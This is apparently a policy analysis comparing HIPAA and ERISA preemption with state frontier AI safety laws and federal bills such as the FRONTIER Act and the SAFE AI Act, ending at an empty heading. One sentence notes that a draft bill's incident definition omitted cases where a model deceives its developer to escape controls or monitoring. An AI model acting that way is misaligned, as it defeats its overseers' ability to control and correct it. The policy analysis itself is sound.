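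### One format for claims

In 2000 American health care used about 400 formats for electronic claims, according to HHS's *Health Insurance Reform* (2000), the regulation that set the national standards. Most doctors billed several insurers, so they had to produce several formats or keep sending paper. The industry asked Congress for national standards and estimated that the standards could save up to $9 billion a year, according to an HHS background page.

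HHS set standards for eight transactions, including submitting a claim, checking whether a patient has coverage and paying the provider. Each standard specifies what data a message contains and how the data is arranged, so an insurer's computer can read the message without anyone retyping it. An insurer may not refuse or delay a claim because it arrives in the standard format. Doctors may still bill on paper, but those who bill electronically must use the standard or pay a clearinghouse to convert their data. A state would generally need an exception from HHS to require a contrary format, because HIPAA protects stricter state laws only on privacy.

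HHS forecast that the standards would save $36.9 billion and cost $7.0 billion over ten years. It set the net saving of $29.9 billion against the cost of the Privacy Rule. The draft regulation had forecast a net saving of $1.5 billion over five years. Most of the increase came from the longer period, since organisations would pay for new software first and save money every year afterwards. For the saving on each claim, HHS used the midpoint of the ranges in a 1993 industry report because it had no better evidence. It expected electronic billing to keep growing even without HIPAA, and credited the standards with only 11.2% of the growth in electronic claims.

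Later figures do not test that forecast. CAQH (2025), a non-profit alliance of insurers and trade associations, estimates that the industry "avoided" $258 billion in administrative costs in a year, about three times what it spent on the transactions. That estimate seems to cover all savings from automation, and CAQH does not estimate what would have happened without HIPAA. CAQH also has an interest in the result because it helps write the rules for these transactions. Its figures for individual transactions are more useful. An electronic transaction costs a medical provider roughly $3 and a manual one $7 to $8, so a standard could pay for itself by moving a modest share of claims off paper.

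Medical insurers handle 98% of claims electronically but only 24% of attachments, the supporting documents that accompany some claims. This may be partly because HHS set no standard for attachments in 2000 and still had none in 2011. But only 40% of requests for an insurer's approval before treatment are fully electronic, even though they have had a standard since 2000. A common format may not help much if each insurer wants different clinical evidence.

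### Over 1,200 sets of instructions

The standards left many choices to insurers, as HHS's *Administrative Simplification* (2011) explains. One insurer might answer a query immediately and another overnight. Some accepted a direct connection, while others worked only through a clearinghouse. When a doctor's office asked whether a patient had coverage, an insurer could comply by answering just "yes", without saying how much the patient would have to pay.

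Insurers set out their choices in companion guides, manuals to read alongside the national standard. The American Medical Association counted more than 1,200 of these guides. HHS believed the guides had "subverted the goal of administrative simplification", because a doctor still had to learn each insurer's version of the same federal standard.

In the Affordable Care Act of 2010, Congress told HHS to adopt "a single set of operating rules for each transaction." Operating rules specify details that a standard leaves open. For example, an insurer that receives a question about coverage must now state the patient's share of the cost for listed services, including hospital and emergency care. HHS adopted rules that CAQH had written for questions about coverage and claim status, and gave the industry until January 2013 to comply. Another regulation, HHS's *Administrative Simplification* (2012),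 covered electronic payments.

HHS decided that retail pharmacies needed no operating rules because their standard was already detailed enough to leave no gaps. The rest of the industry kept using companion guides, but CMS (2012), the HHS agency that runs Medicare, explained that insurers now had to write them on a standard template.

Adoption of electronic transactions rose after the operating rules took effect. An earlier CAQH survey found that 70.5% of coverage checks and 61.4% of claim payments were fully electronic (HIT Consultant, 2016). In the 2025 survey, the figures for medical insurers were 96% and about 80%. The operating rules may have contributed to the increase, but software also improved over those years, and there was no comparison group of insurers without the rules.

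Little of this variation came from the states, which had mostly left billing formats alone. Private companies had created most of the 400 formats and wrote the companion guides, so a law that only overrode state billing rules would have changed little. Any savings came from making private companies use the same format, and then from specifying it in more detail.

Billing also suits a single standard unusually well because following the strictest claim format would not satisfy an insurer whose computers use a different one.

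### How ERISA treats employers' health plans

ERISA overrides state laws that "relate to any employee benefit plan", but it lets states regulate insurance. A state can therefore regulate the insurer when an employer buys coverage. But if the employer is self-insured, meaning that it pays its employees' medical claims itself, state insurance law does not apply to the plan, even if the employer hires an insurer to process the claims. About 61% of people with employer coverage, or roughly a third of everyone with health coverage, are in self-insured plans, according to *Federal Policy Options to Realize the Potential of APCDs* (Fiedler and Young, 2020).

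ERISA preempts state law more broadly than the billing standards do. It regulates how employers run their plans and report on them but does not guarantee employees any particular benefits, so it can displace a state law on a subject that no federal rule covers.

### Vermont's claims database

In 2005 Vermont's legislature created an all-payer claims database, which collects records of medical bills from insurers, public programmes and employers' plans. The records show what treatment each patient received and what it cost, so officials and researchers can compare prices and look for treatments that work better or cost less. By 2016 seventeen other states had passed similar laws.

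The insurer Liberty Mutual had a self-insured health plan for its staff and their families. The plan covered more than 80,000 people across all 50 states, but only about 137 in Vermont. Vermont did not require reports from plans with fewer than 200 members in the state. However, Liberty Mutual's claims were processed by Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, which handled claims for several thousand Vermonters and had to report on all of them, including those in Liberty Mutual's plan.

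In August 2011 Vermont subpoenaed the data and threatened Blue Cross with fines of up to $2,000 a day and a suspension of up to six months. Liberty Mutual told Blue Cross not to comply, partly because it feared that disclosing confidential information would breach its duties to the plan's members. It then sued Vermont. The state won in the trial court but lost 2–1 on appeal.

In *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016), the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that ERISA preempted Vermont's law as it applied to plans like Liberty Mutual's. Justice Kennedy reasoned that reporting and record-keeping are central to running a benefit plan and that Congress wanted one national system for them. "Differing, or even parallel, regulations from multiple jurisdictions" could waste money, so Vermont's law was preempted even if it required much the same information as other states' laws. It was also preempted even though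 Vermont wanted the data to study health care, while ERISA's reports are meant to protect the money behind employees' benefits.

Vermont argued that Liberty Mutual had not shown that the law cost it anything. Kennedy replied that a plan can sue before it faces many inconsistent demands. The extra cost here was probably small, because Blue Cross already sent Vermont the same kind of data for its other customers. In *Opinion analysis* on SCOTUSblog, Mann described the majority's reasoning as "the most cursory". But Kennedy was interpreting a statute that put uniformity first, and such a statute can preempt a state law even if no one has measured the law's burden.

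The federal system that displaced Vermont's did not collect the same data. Justice Kennedy noted that the Secretary of Labor might have the power to require that data but had exempted self-insured health plans from annual financial reports. Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have upheld the Vermont law because it served a different purpose from ERISA and did not impose the kind of burden that the Court had previously found sufficient for preemption.

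### What the states lost

Self-insured employers supplied about 20% of the data in Vermont's database. Within weeks of the ruling, plans in Colorado, Utah, Maryland, Minnesota and Oregon had also dropped out or stopped sending data, according to a news report quoted in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Supreme Court Decisions Have Consequences*. One person Mershon interviewed for CQ Roll Call thought employers left to avoid the expense of reporting rather than to defend their rights under ERISA.

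*Impact of Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual Decision* (Schubert 2017), a memo from Oregon's health authority, reports that after the ruling the state's data captured about $300 million less in commercial spending and about a million fewer member-months, each of which is one person's coverage for one month. Insurers' corrections to past records could also overwrite data that self-insured plans had supplied before the ruling.

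States can still require data from insurers and from plans for state and local government employees, and other self-insured plans can submit it voluntarily. Fiedler and Young found only scattered evidence of how many do so. Massachusetts estimated that it received data on about 25% of people in self-insured plans, and Maryland reported 25–30%, most of them in government plans. Large employers are the most likely to self-insure, so the missing data also distort comparisons and make the databases a poor guide to what large employers pay.

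### Attempts to recover the data

Justice Breyer agreed with the majority but suggested how states could still get the data. The Labor Department could collect it and share it with them, or authorise a state to collect it on the department's behalf. In July 2016 the department began work on a regulation. *Next Steps for APCDs*, from NASHP, an academy for state health officials, treated that regulation as a possible fix. Four years later, Fiedler and Young were still urging federal agencies to do what Breyer had suggested.

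In December 2020, Congress took the smaller step of giving the Labor Department a year to establish a standard format for employers' plans to report voluntarily to state databases (statute reprinted by FindLaw). It also offered grants of $2.5 million over three years to create or improve databases (Kizer 2021, *All or Nothing*). An advisory committee recommended a format based on the Common Data Layout, which the states' own database council had developed (NADP's *New State APCD Report Released*). A common format makes reporting cheaper for willing employers but doesn't compel the others to report. BenefitsPRO reported in February 2025 that a working group organised by the Aspen Institute still listed the states' inability to require this data as a notable limitation.

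The databases also had problems that preemption did not cause. Fiedler and Young point out that each state set its own format and access rules, which made it hard to combine data across states. Half the population lived in states with no database. Fiedler and Young would prefer a single national database, which could benefit from economies of scale and give employers one place to report. If Congress does not go that far, they would let the states collect the data. They object that ERISA stopped the state programmes without supplying a national one.

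### What employers gain from one law

Employers defend ERISA by pointing first to the size of plans like Liberty Mutual's. Breyer warned that self-insured plans, which by one estimate in the case covered 93 million Americans, could face 50 or more conflicting sets of reporting rules. Kennedy quoted a warning from an earlier decision that if plan administrators had to master the laws of 50 states, employees would eventually bear the cost. On this view, ERISA's uniformity helps companies offer the same coverage to staff everywhere, and an employer that found state rules too burdensome might offer less.

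That benefit is plausible, and a count of lost state data leaves it out, but its size is hard to estimate. Fiedler and Young knew of no estimate of what it costs a plan to report to a state database. They thought the extra cost might be modest, because many insurers and plan administrators already send nearly identical data to commercial databases. The popularity of self-insurance does not show how large the benefit is either, since employers may self-insure to avoid particular state taxes and coverage requirements as well as differences between states. About 39% of people with employer coverage are in insured plans, which must follow state insurance law, though many of those plans belong to small firms that operate in one state.

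### Why these rules are imperfect comparisons

The billing standards are weak evidence of what patients would lose under a privacy ceiling. Few people care how a computer arranges the data in a claim, but a state's rule on who may see a psychiatric record can matter a great deal to the patient. A hospital also has to use the same claim format as the insurer, while two hospitals can exchange a patient's file even if one needs an extra signature first.

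ERISA's preemption clause, by contrast, extends well beyond the subjects that federal law regulates. Congress could write a much narrower privacy ceiling that overrode stricter state rules on, say, patients' authorisations only where HHS had written its own. The Vermont law in *Gobeille* also required plans to disclose medical data, while most stricter privacy laws restrict disclosure, so someone who cares mainly about confidentiality might welcome its preemption.

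The two systems also overlap with HIPAA's privacy floor. HHS believed that HIPAA left ERISA's preemption of state law intact, so a self-insured plan may be free of some strict state privacy laws that bind an insurer in the same state. Comparing their compliance costs could help show what those laws cost. But the same insurer often processes claims for both kinds of plan and may follow the stricter procedure for all of them, which would obscure the difference.

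## State AI safety laws and the federal proposals to displace them

ERISA displaced state rules even where federal law required little of employers' plans. The first federal attempt to stop state AI laws, the 2025 moratorium, would have had much the same effect. Since then, three states have enacted safety laws for frontier developers, and the main House bills have adopted many of their requirements. The federal proposals still differ on whether states may require more than Congress does.

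### What three states require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and an amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 in spring 2026. By October, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counted all three as enacted.

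The laws are similar. Each covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which only very large training runs reach. They mainly address catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A company that has trained such a model must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions when it releases the model. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to someone's injury.

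Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. It must explain what level of danger would make them act, how they protect model weights, and how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally. They must review the framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days.

The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and penalties. The table relies largely on *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The comparison dates from shortly before Illinois's governor signed SB 315.

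| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who must publish a safety framework | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
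| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required for large developers |
| Filing ownership details with the state | Not required | Required for large developers | Required for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours and pays for the Illinois audit will satisfy most of the corresponding rules in all three states. It must still make separate ownership filings in New York and Illinois.

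SB 53 also lets California defer to a federal incident-reporting standard even if Congress does not preempt state law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, may designate a federal standard that is about as strict as the state's or stricter. A developer that follows the designated standard then counts as complying with California's reporting rule.

It is too early to say how the laws will work in practice. California is still deciding how to implement SB 53, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

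By contrast, Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024 and since narrowed, regulates companies' use of AI to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a flat. A bank could fall under that kind of law without training a model, and a frontier developer might have few duties under it if nobody used its models for such decisions. The difference matters because several federal proposals would displace state rules on developing AI but keep state rules on using it.

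### Stopping the states without a federal rule

According to FPF, the moratorium in the 2025 budget bill would have kept states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, while exempting laws that made AI easier to adopt. It would have blocked enforcement of Colorado's law as well as any state safety law. Supporters offered to cut the ban from ten years to five, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

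The idea returned that September in H.R. 5388. Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) describes the bill as combining a federal plan for American leadership in AI with a temporary moratorium on certain state laws. The House referred it to many committees.

A ban of this kind must comply with *Murphy v. NCAA*, the sports betting case. Defenders of the ban can compare it to the Airline Deregulation Act, but the comparison is limited because airlines remained under detailed federal safety regulation after 1978, while Congress had written no safety rules for frontier developers in 2025.

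The Senate's version instead made the moratorium a condition of receiving certain federal broadband money. Congress has more freedom to attach conditions to grants, because a state can refuse the money. But a state could have kept its AI laws by giving up the money, so this version would not have guaranteed developers a single national standard.

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, because preemption requires a federal law, such as a statute or a regulation that a statute authorises. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some broadband funds. The order also directed two other agencies to consider whether their existing powers could displace state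 rules, and White House advisers to recommend legislation.

States continued to legislate after the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following spring. Some states may have dropped or softened bills because of the order, but a list of enacted laws wouldn't show that.

In March 2026, the advisers recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens. A court would need a definition of "undue burdens" to apply that standard. A company that thinks 15 days is reasonable might consider a 72-hour deadline an undue burden, while the state that chose the deadline might consider the burden modest.

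Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee published a draft bill the same month. According to PYMNTS's *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill to Set Federal 'Framework'* (2026), it resembled the White House's plan in many respects but would have let state attorneys general continue to enforce protections for children and hold developers liable for AI systems that were defectively designed or unreasonably dangerous. The liability power could matter a good deal for safety even if every state safety statute disappeared, because a developer facing a product liability claim has a reason to test its models.

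### A three-year bar on regulating development

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the first of these proposals to pair broad preemption with detailed safety duties. Section 121 would have stopped states from establishing, continuing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

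The draft would have preserved state laws of general application, state laws about what happens after a company makes a model available, and any powers the draft granted to states. It would also have preserved common law remedies, so a person injured by an AI system could still have sued for negligence.

Development would have been hard to distinguish from deployment. Suppose a state prohibited chatbots from giving minors instructions for self-harm. The law would apply to a product already on the market, which suggests that it would survive preemption. But if a company could comply only by retraining its model, it could argue that the state was regulating development. FPF expected similar uncertainty for any law that requires changes to how a company trains, tests or designs a model before release, and noted that many state AI laws don't clearly separate the two stages.

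The three frontier laws regulate development directly, so they would almost certainly have been preempted. Developers would instead have had federal duties that were looser in some respects and stricter in others.

The federal draft would have given developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours in an emergency. Those deadlines match California's, but they are up to twelve days longer than New York and Illinois allow. The draft's definition of an incident was broader in that it did not require harm, but narrower in that it left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The draft would have protected whistleblowers from retaliation, but it would not have made developers set up the internal channel for anonymous reports that California and Illinois require.

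The draft's audit requirements were stricter than any state's. It would have required large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed verification organisation every six months to check that they were following the law and judge whether their precautions were adequate. Illinois requires an outside audit but doesn't license the auditors. The federal audit requirement, like the bar on state laws, would have lapsed after three years.

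FPF suggests that the draft's penalties, at most $1 million per violation per day, may be less stringent than the states' because the state laws don't clearly cap what a company owes for one day, so a state could count several violations at once. But the federal penalty could be much larger for a single violation that lasts many days. A developer that failed to publish its framework for 30 days would have risked $30 million under the draft, while under California's law it would risk $1 million if a court treated the lapse as one violation.

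The draft's preemption also covered more developers than its duties did. The duties applied only to companies with a model above 10²⁶ operations and more than $50 million in revenue, while the bar on state laws protected the developer of "any" model, however small. States could not have written their own development rules even for companies exempt from the draft's duties.

### A narrower bar with no end date

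Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the safety provisions as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, with four more sponsors from both parties. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) no longer covers everything about model development. It would stop a state from adopting or enforcing a law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in any of three subjects:

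1. Disclosing information about catastrophic risks, including safety policies and test results.
2. Having outsiders audit or certify a developer's handling of those risks.
3. Reporting safety incidents to a government.

States could still pass general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and decide what AI their own agencies buy. A law like Colorado's would be much less likely to be preempted under this bill than under the June draft, because discrimination in hiring or lending is not one of the three subjects.

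The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names three state safety laws as the override's targets: SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. This makes the bill a narrow ceiling, the type that Schwartz preferred for privacy, but it covers nearly everything that the three laws regulate.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the June draft's, but Section 9 has no expiry date. A state that disliked the June draft could have waited three years for the preemption to expire, while under the FRONTIER Act it would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

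The word "new" will cause trouble if Congress leaves it undefined. If it means obligations that a state creates after the federal act passes, SB 53 would survive, which is plainly not what the sponsors want. More likely it means obligations beyond the federal ones. But then California might keep any part of SB 53 that merely repeats federal law, along with its own fines for violations, and both governments could penalize a developer for the same late report.

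The three subjects also cover what a developer tells people, who checks its work, and what it reports, but they don't obviously cover the precautions themselves. Read literally, the bill would bar a state from making a developer publish how it protects its model weights but would let the state order the developer to encrypt them. Developers would answer that such an order obstructs the federal scheme, the kind of argument that defeated the airbag claim in *Geier*. They could also point to the clause that preserves state rules on using AI on the condition that the state impose no substantive obligations on developers about training or release. That condition suggests the sponsors assumed that states would stay out of development altogether, though the operative clause doesn't go that far.

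Another problem comes from the bill's thresholds. The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into tiers, mostly by how much they spend on AI:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | The duties above, a published safety framework and a yearly compliance audit |
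| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | The duties above and ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

A frontier developer that has $600 million in annual revenue and has spent $800 million on AI over three years counts as a large developer in California, which requires it to publish a safety framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would not count as large, so it would have no federal duty to publish one, and no state could impose that duty. The bill also lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds by regulation, which would put more companies in this position.

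For heavily funded companies with little revenue, though, the FRONTIER Act would be stricter than California's law. A start-up with $100 million in annual revenue and $2 billion of AI spending over three years would be a large developer under the federal bill but not under the state law.

Companies' state duties would end before the federal ones were complete. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing verification organisations, and agencies often miss such deadlines. Section 9 doesn't delay the override until those rules are written. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports the bill overall, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

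Outside section 9, the bill also overrides some state law by making licensed verification organisations immune from suits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury, which would require clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. An auditor who carelessly approved a dangerous model would therefore not be liable under any state's negligence law. The June draft had a similar immunity. Section 9 omits that draft's sentence protecting common-law remedies, but ordinary negligence law should still survive because it doesn't target AI developers.

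In exchange for the override, states could help enforce the federal act. State attorneys general who opt in would receive developers' assessment reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A suit by the US Attorney General over the same violations would pause the state's suit. State attorneys general have a comparable power to enforce HIPAA, but in HIPAA suits they can add claims under their own states' privacy laws.

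The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power goes well beyond the state laws, which rely on disclosure, reporting and fines. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding each time. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. The bill makes this the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, but it doesn't mention orders by states.

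AI safety groups liked the July bill much better than the June draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but still wanted changes, and AVERI's policy director welcomed the narrower preemption. Trahan's office chose which comments to publish, so they are not a fair sample of opinion. Not every group that praised the bill accepted its ceiling on state law. The advocacy group Encode AI called the bill "a step in the right direction" in July, but in September it signed a letter asking senators to let states go further than Congress.

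### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

That letter went out while senators from both parties were negotiating their own bill. On 10 September 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce it as early as the following week. Within a day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go, though it was still the most likely vehicle for AI safety legislation that year.

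According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, the Senate draft would have required AI companies to take reasonable precautions (a "duty of care"), let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. How much state law it would displace depends on wording that the summary doesn't give. A duty of care is also harder to compare with state law than a reporting deadline is. For example, Illinois's audit rule would add little if a federal court held that reasonable care required an outside audit, but that would become clear only after a lawsuit.

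Two days after Stan's article appeared, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for binding federal safety standards and mandatory independent audits. ARI (2026), which published the letter, joined them in asking for "a strong floor" that preserved states' right to add to it. The letter warned against replacing strong state laws with weaker federal standards.

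On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic, one of the developers these bills would regulate, had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. The Next Web reported that the draft would override some state laws, and that Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A company that wants its bill to displace only a few state laws has reason to word the clause precisely, because courts will apply the text Congress enacts rather than the company's later explanation of it.

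### Two proposals to keep stricter state laws

On 19 November 2026 Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. According to Jacobs's office, the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and let the government stop a model that presents a serious and immediate danger. Much of that resembles the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that the SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger protections.

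Support for a floor crosses party lines. Maloy, a Republican from Utah, said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". The FRONTIER Act, which contains a ceiling, also had sponsors from both parties.

On the same day, Congresswoman Lori Trahan moved towards a federal floor with a revised FRONTIER Act that would also keep stricter state laws. In July, her office had praised the original bill for giving developers "a single, clear national standard to build on" in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*.

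The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still asking experts for comments on the bill's text when they released the outline, so they had yet to settle how a court would decide whether a state law is stronger. A 72-hour deadline is clearly stricter than a 15-day one, but audit rules are harder to compare. If the federal law required a yearly audit by a licensed auditor and Illinois required more frequent audits without requiring a license, each rule would be stricter in one respect. A developer could satisfy both by hiring a licensed auditor on Illinois's schedule, so the rules would not be contrary under HIPAA's wording, and nobody would have to decide which was stricter. A clause that preserved "stronger" state laws without an initial test for conflict would leave that question to the courts.

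## How far the health privacy record applies to AI safety

The SAFE AI Act would give frontier AI the kind of federal floor that HIPAA gave health privacy. But the two industries are very different. Some differences make it more costly to let state rules vary, while others make it riskier to rely on a single federal rule.

### A few national developers

HHS expected the Privacy Rule to bind more than 600,000 health care providers, and most hospitals operated in one state. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that about five to eight companies fall under SB 53, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All of them sell throughout the country, so none can avoid differences between state laws as a hospital operating only in Ohio can. A larger share of the AI industry than of health care would therefore have to follow several states' rules, which makes the case for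 a ceiling stronger than HIPAA's record suggests.

The total cost may still be small, because so few companies would bear it. If differing state laws cost each of eight developers $5 million a year, the industry would pay $40 million a year. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. A state rule that delayed a release by a month might cost a developer more than years of reports, but none of the three existing state laws requires approval before release. The case for a ceiling would become much stronger if states began to require such approval.

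AI safety also has less state law to displace than medical privacy did. HHS accepted uniform billing formats partly because states had mostly not regulated them. Only three states regulate frontier safety, so in this respect it looks more like billing than medical privacy. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress is most likely to preempt state law after conflicting laws begin to multiply but before they become entrenched. State frontier safety law is probably at that stage now.

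### One model for every state

A hospital chain can use different consent forms in Ohio and Texas, but an AI developer trains a model once, at great expense, and releases it everywhere. If one state required changes to the training, the developer would probably make them for every customer, so that state would in effect set national policy. This is a good argument for federal control over how companies build models, but a weaker one for federal control over disclosure, because a developer can publish one safety framework that includes everything the states require.

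The case for state experiments is weaker for AI safety because people in different states use the same models. Economists could study health privacy laws by comparing hospitals that had to obey them with similar hospitals in other states that did not. They can't compare catastrophic risk in California and Nevada this way, and catastrophes are too rare to count anyway. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as laboratories for AI law. States can learn whether companies can meet a deadline, what their reports contain, and whether auditors find problems that the company missed, but they would learn much less about whether these requirements make anyone safer.

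### Harm that crosses borders

A clinic that leaks a file is usually in the same state as the patient, but if an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims could be anywhere. According to Biometric Update, the White House's March 2026 recommendations described AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security, and concluded that states should not regulate it. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* responds that these are reasons for Congress to regulate AI, but not reasons why states cannot.

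Just Security is right about the risk of harm. A state that would suffer only part of a catastrophe may require too few precautions, and a federal floor corrects that. The justification for a ceiling is different, that strict states impose costs on people elsewhere. They can, but California bears a good part of the cost of its own rules because many of the leading companies are based there. Its legislators therefore have some reason to keep those rules affordable, and more reason than legislators in a state with no frontier developers.

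### A fast-changing field with a new regulator

HHS issued the Privacy Rule in 2000, changed it in 2002 and did not make another broad revision until 2013. That pace would be far too slow for AI. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out in *AI Federalism* (November 2025) that ChatGPT was not yet three years old. A federal AI rule could go out of date quickly, and if it set a ceiling, states could not make up for it with stricter rules.

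The FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, has an example of this problem. Its duties start at 10²⁶ operations, and the new Under Secretary must review that threshold at least every two years, taking account of advances in efficiency. But section 3 lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the Under Secretary could not bring that company under the act, and no state could impose its own disclosure, audit or reporting duties on it.

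State laws can also go out of date. Under California's SB 53, officials recommend new definitions and the legislature decides whether to adopt them, while New York's regulators can write rules themselves, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state to plan for changing its thresholds, and even for replacing computing power as the measure, and warned that early policy choices can be hard to undo. If New York's regulators updated their rules quickly, the state's law would differ from California's, so keeping rules current can conflict with keeping them uniform.

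HHS was an established department when it took on health privacy, but it declined to tell hospitals which state laws survived preemption. Frontier AI has no comparable federal regulator. FPF reports that a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework under which some developers share models with the government before release. The FRONTIER Act would create an office with real powers, but the office would need time to hire staff and write rules.

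In the longer run, the shortage of experts favours federal regulation. Few people can judge how dangerous a frontier model is, and state agencies would have to compete with the federal government and developers to hire them. But states can check whether a company has published a document on time, because that takes much less expertise.

### HIPAA's test applied to AI duties

If Congress set minimum duties for frontier developers and copied HIPAA's preemption clause, the federal law would preempt only state laws that were contrary to it and not more stringent.

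Deadlines for reporting incidents would cause little trouble, because a developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline also meets a longer federal one. New York's rule also applies when a developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A company that has such a belief on Monday but no proof until Friday can still satisfy both laws by counting from Monday, although some early reports will turn out to be false alarms.

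Audits are harder to compare. The FRONTIER Act would have licensed organisations assess whether a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A state might instead tell auditors to reject any model whose risk exceeded a fixed limit, whatever its benefits. Imagine that auditors could score risk and benefit on the same scale, and that the state's limit was 2:

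| Model | Risk | Benefit | Federal test: benefit exceeds risk | State test: risk no higher than 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | Pass | Fail |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | Fail | Pass |

Neither test is stricter for every model. A developer could obey both laws by paying for both audits and releasing only models that passed both. But the maker of model A would argue that the state's limit obstructs a federal decision to allow models whose benefits outweigh their risks. If a court agreed, it would have to decide which test was more stringent without a scale for comparing them, and legal skill could not provide one. Bommasani and colleagues say that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation.

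A state duty to publish could conflict directly with federal law. The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact the documents they publish but would not require them to, so a developer could still obey a state law that demanded the full text of a security test. If a federal rule instead forbade developers to publish details that would help someone steal a model's weights, a developer whose test contained such details could not obey both laws.

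HIPAA's test depends on which law is more stringent, so it would not resolve a conflict between a state AI law that is stricter about openness and a federal one that is stricter about security. HIPAA's drafters had an easier job because most of their criteria measure the same thing, protection of privacy. For AI safety, Congress would have to say which aim prevails. It could, for instance, bar states from requiring publication of information that would materially help someone steal or misuse a model. That would settle the most dangerous cases while leaving states free to demand other information.

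HIPAA offers a useful precedent on penalties. HHS left them out of its criteria for deciding whether a state law is more stringent than the federal rule. Congress could do the same for AI, so that the size of a state law's fines would not affect whether it is preempted.

### Who would decide

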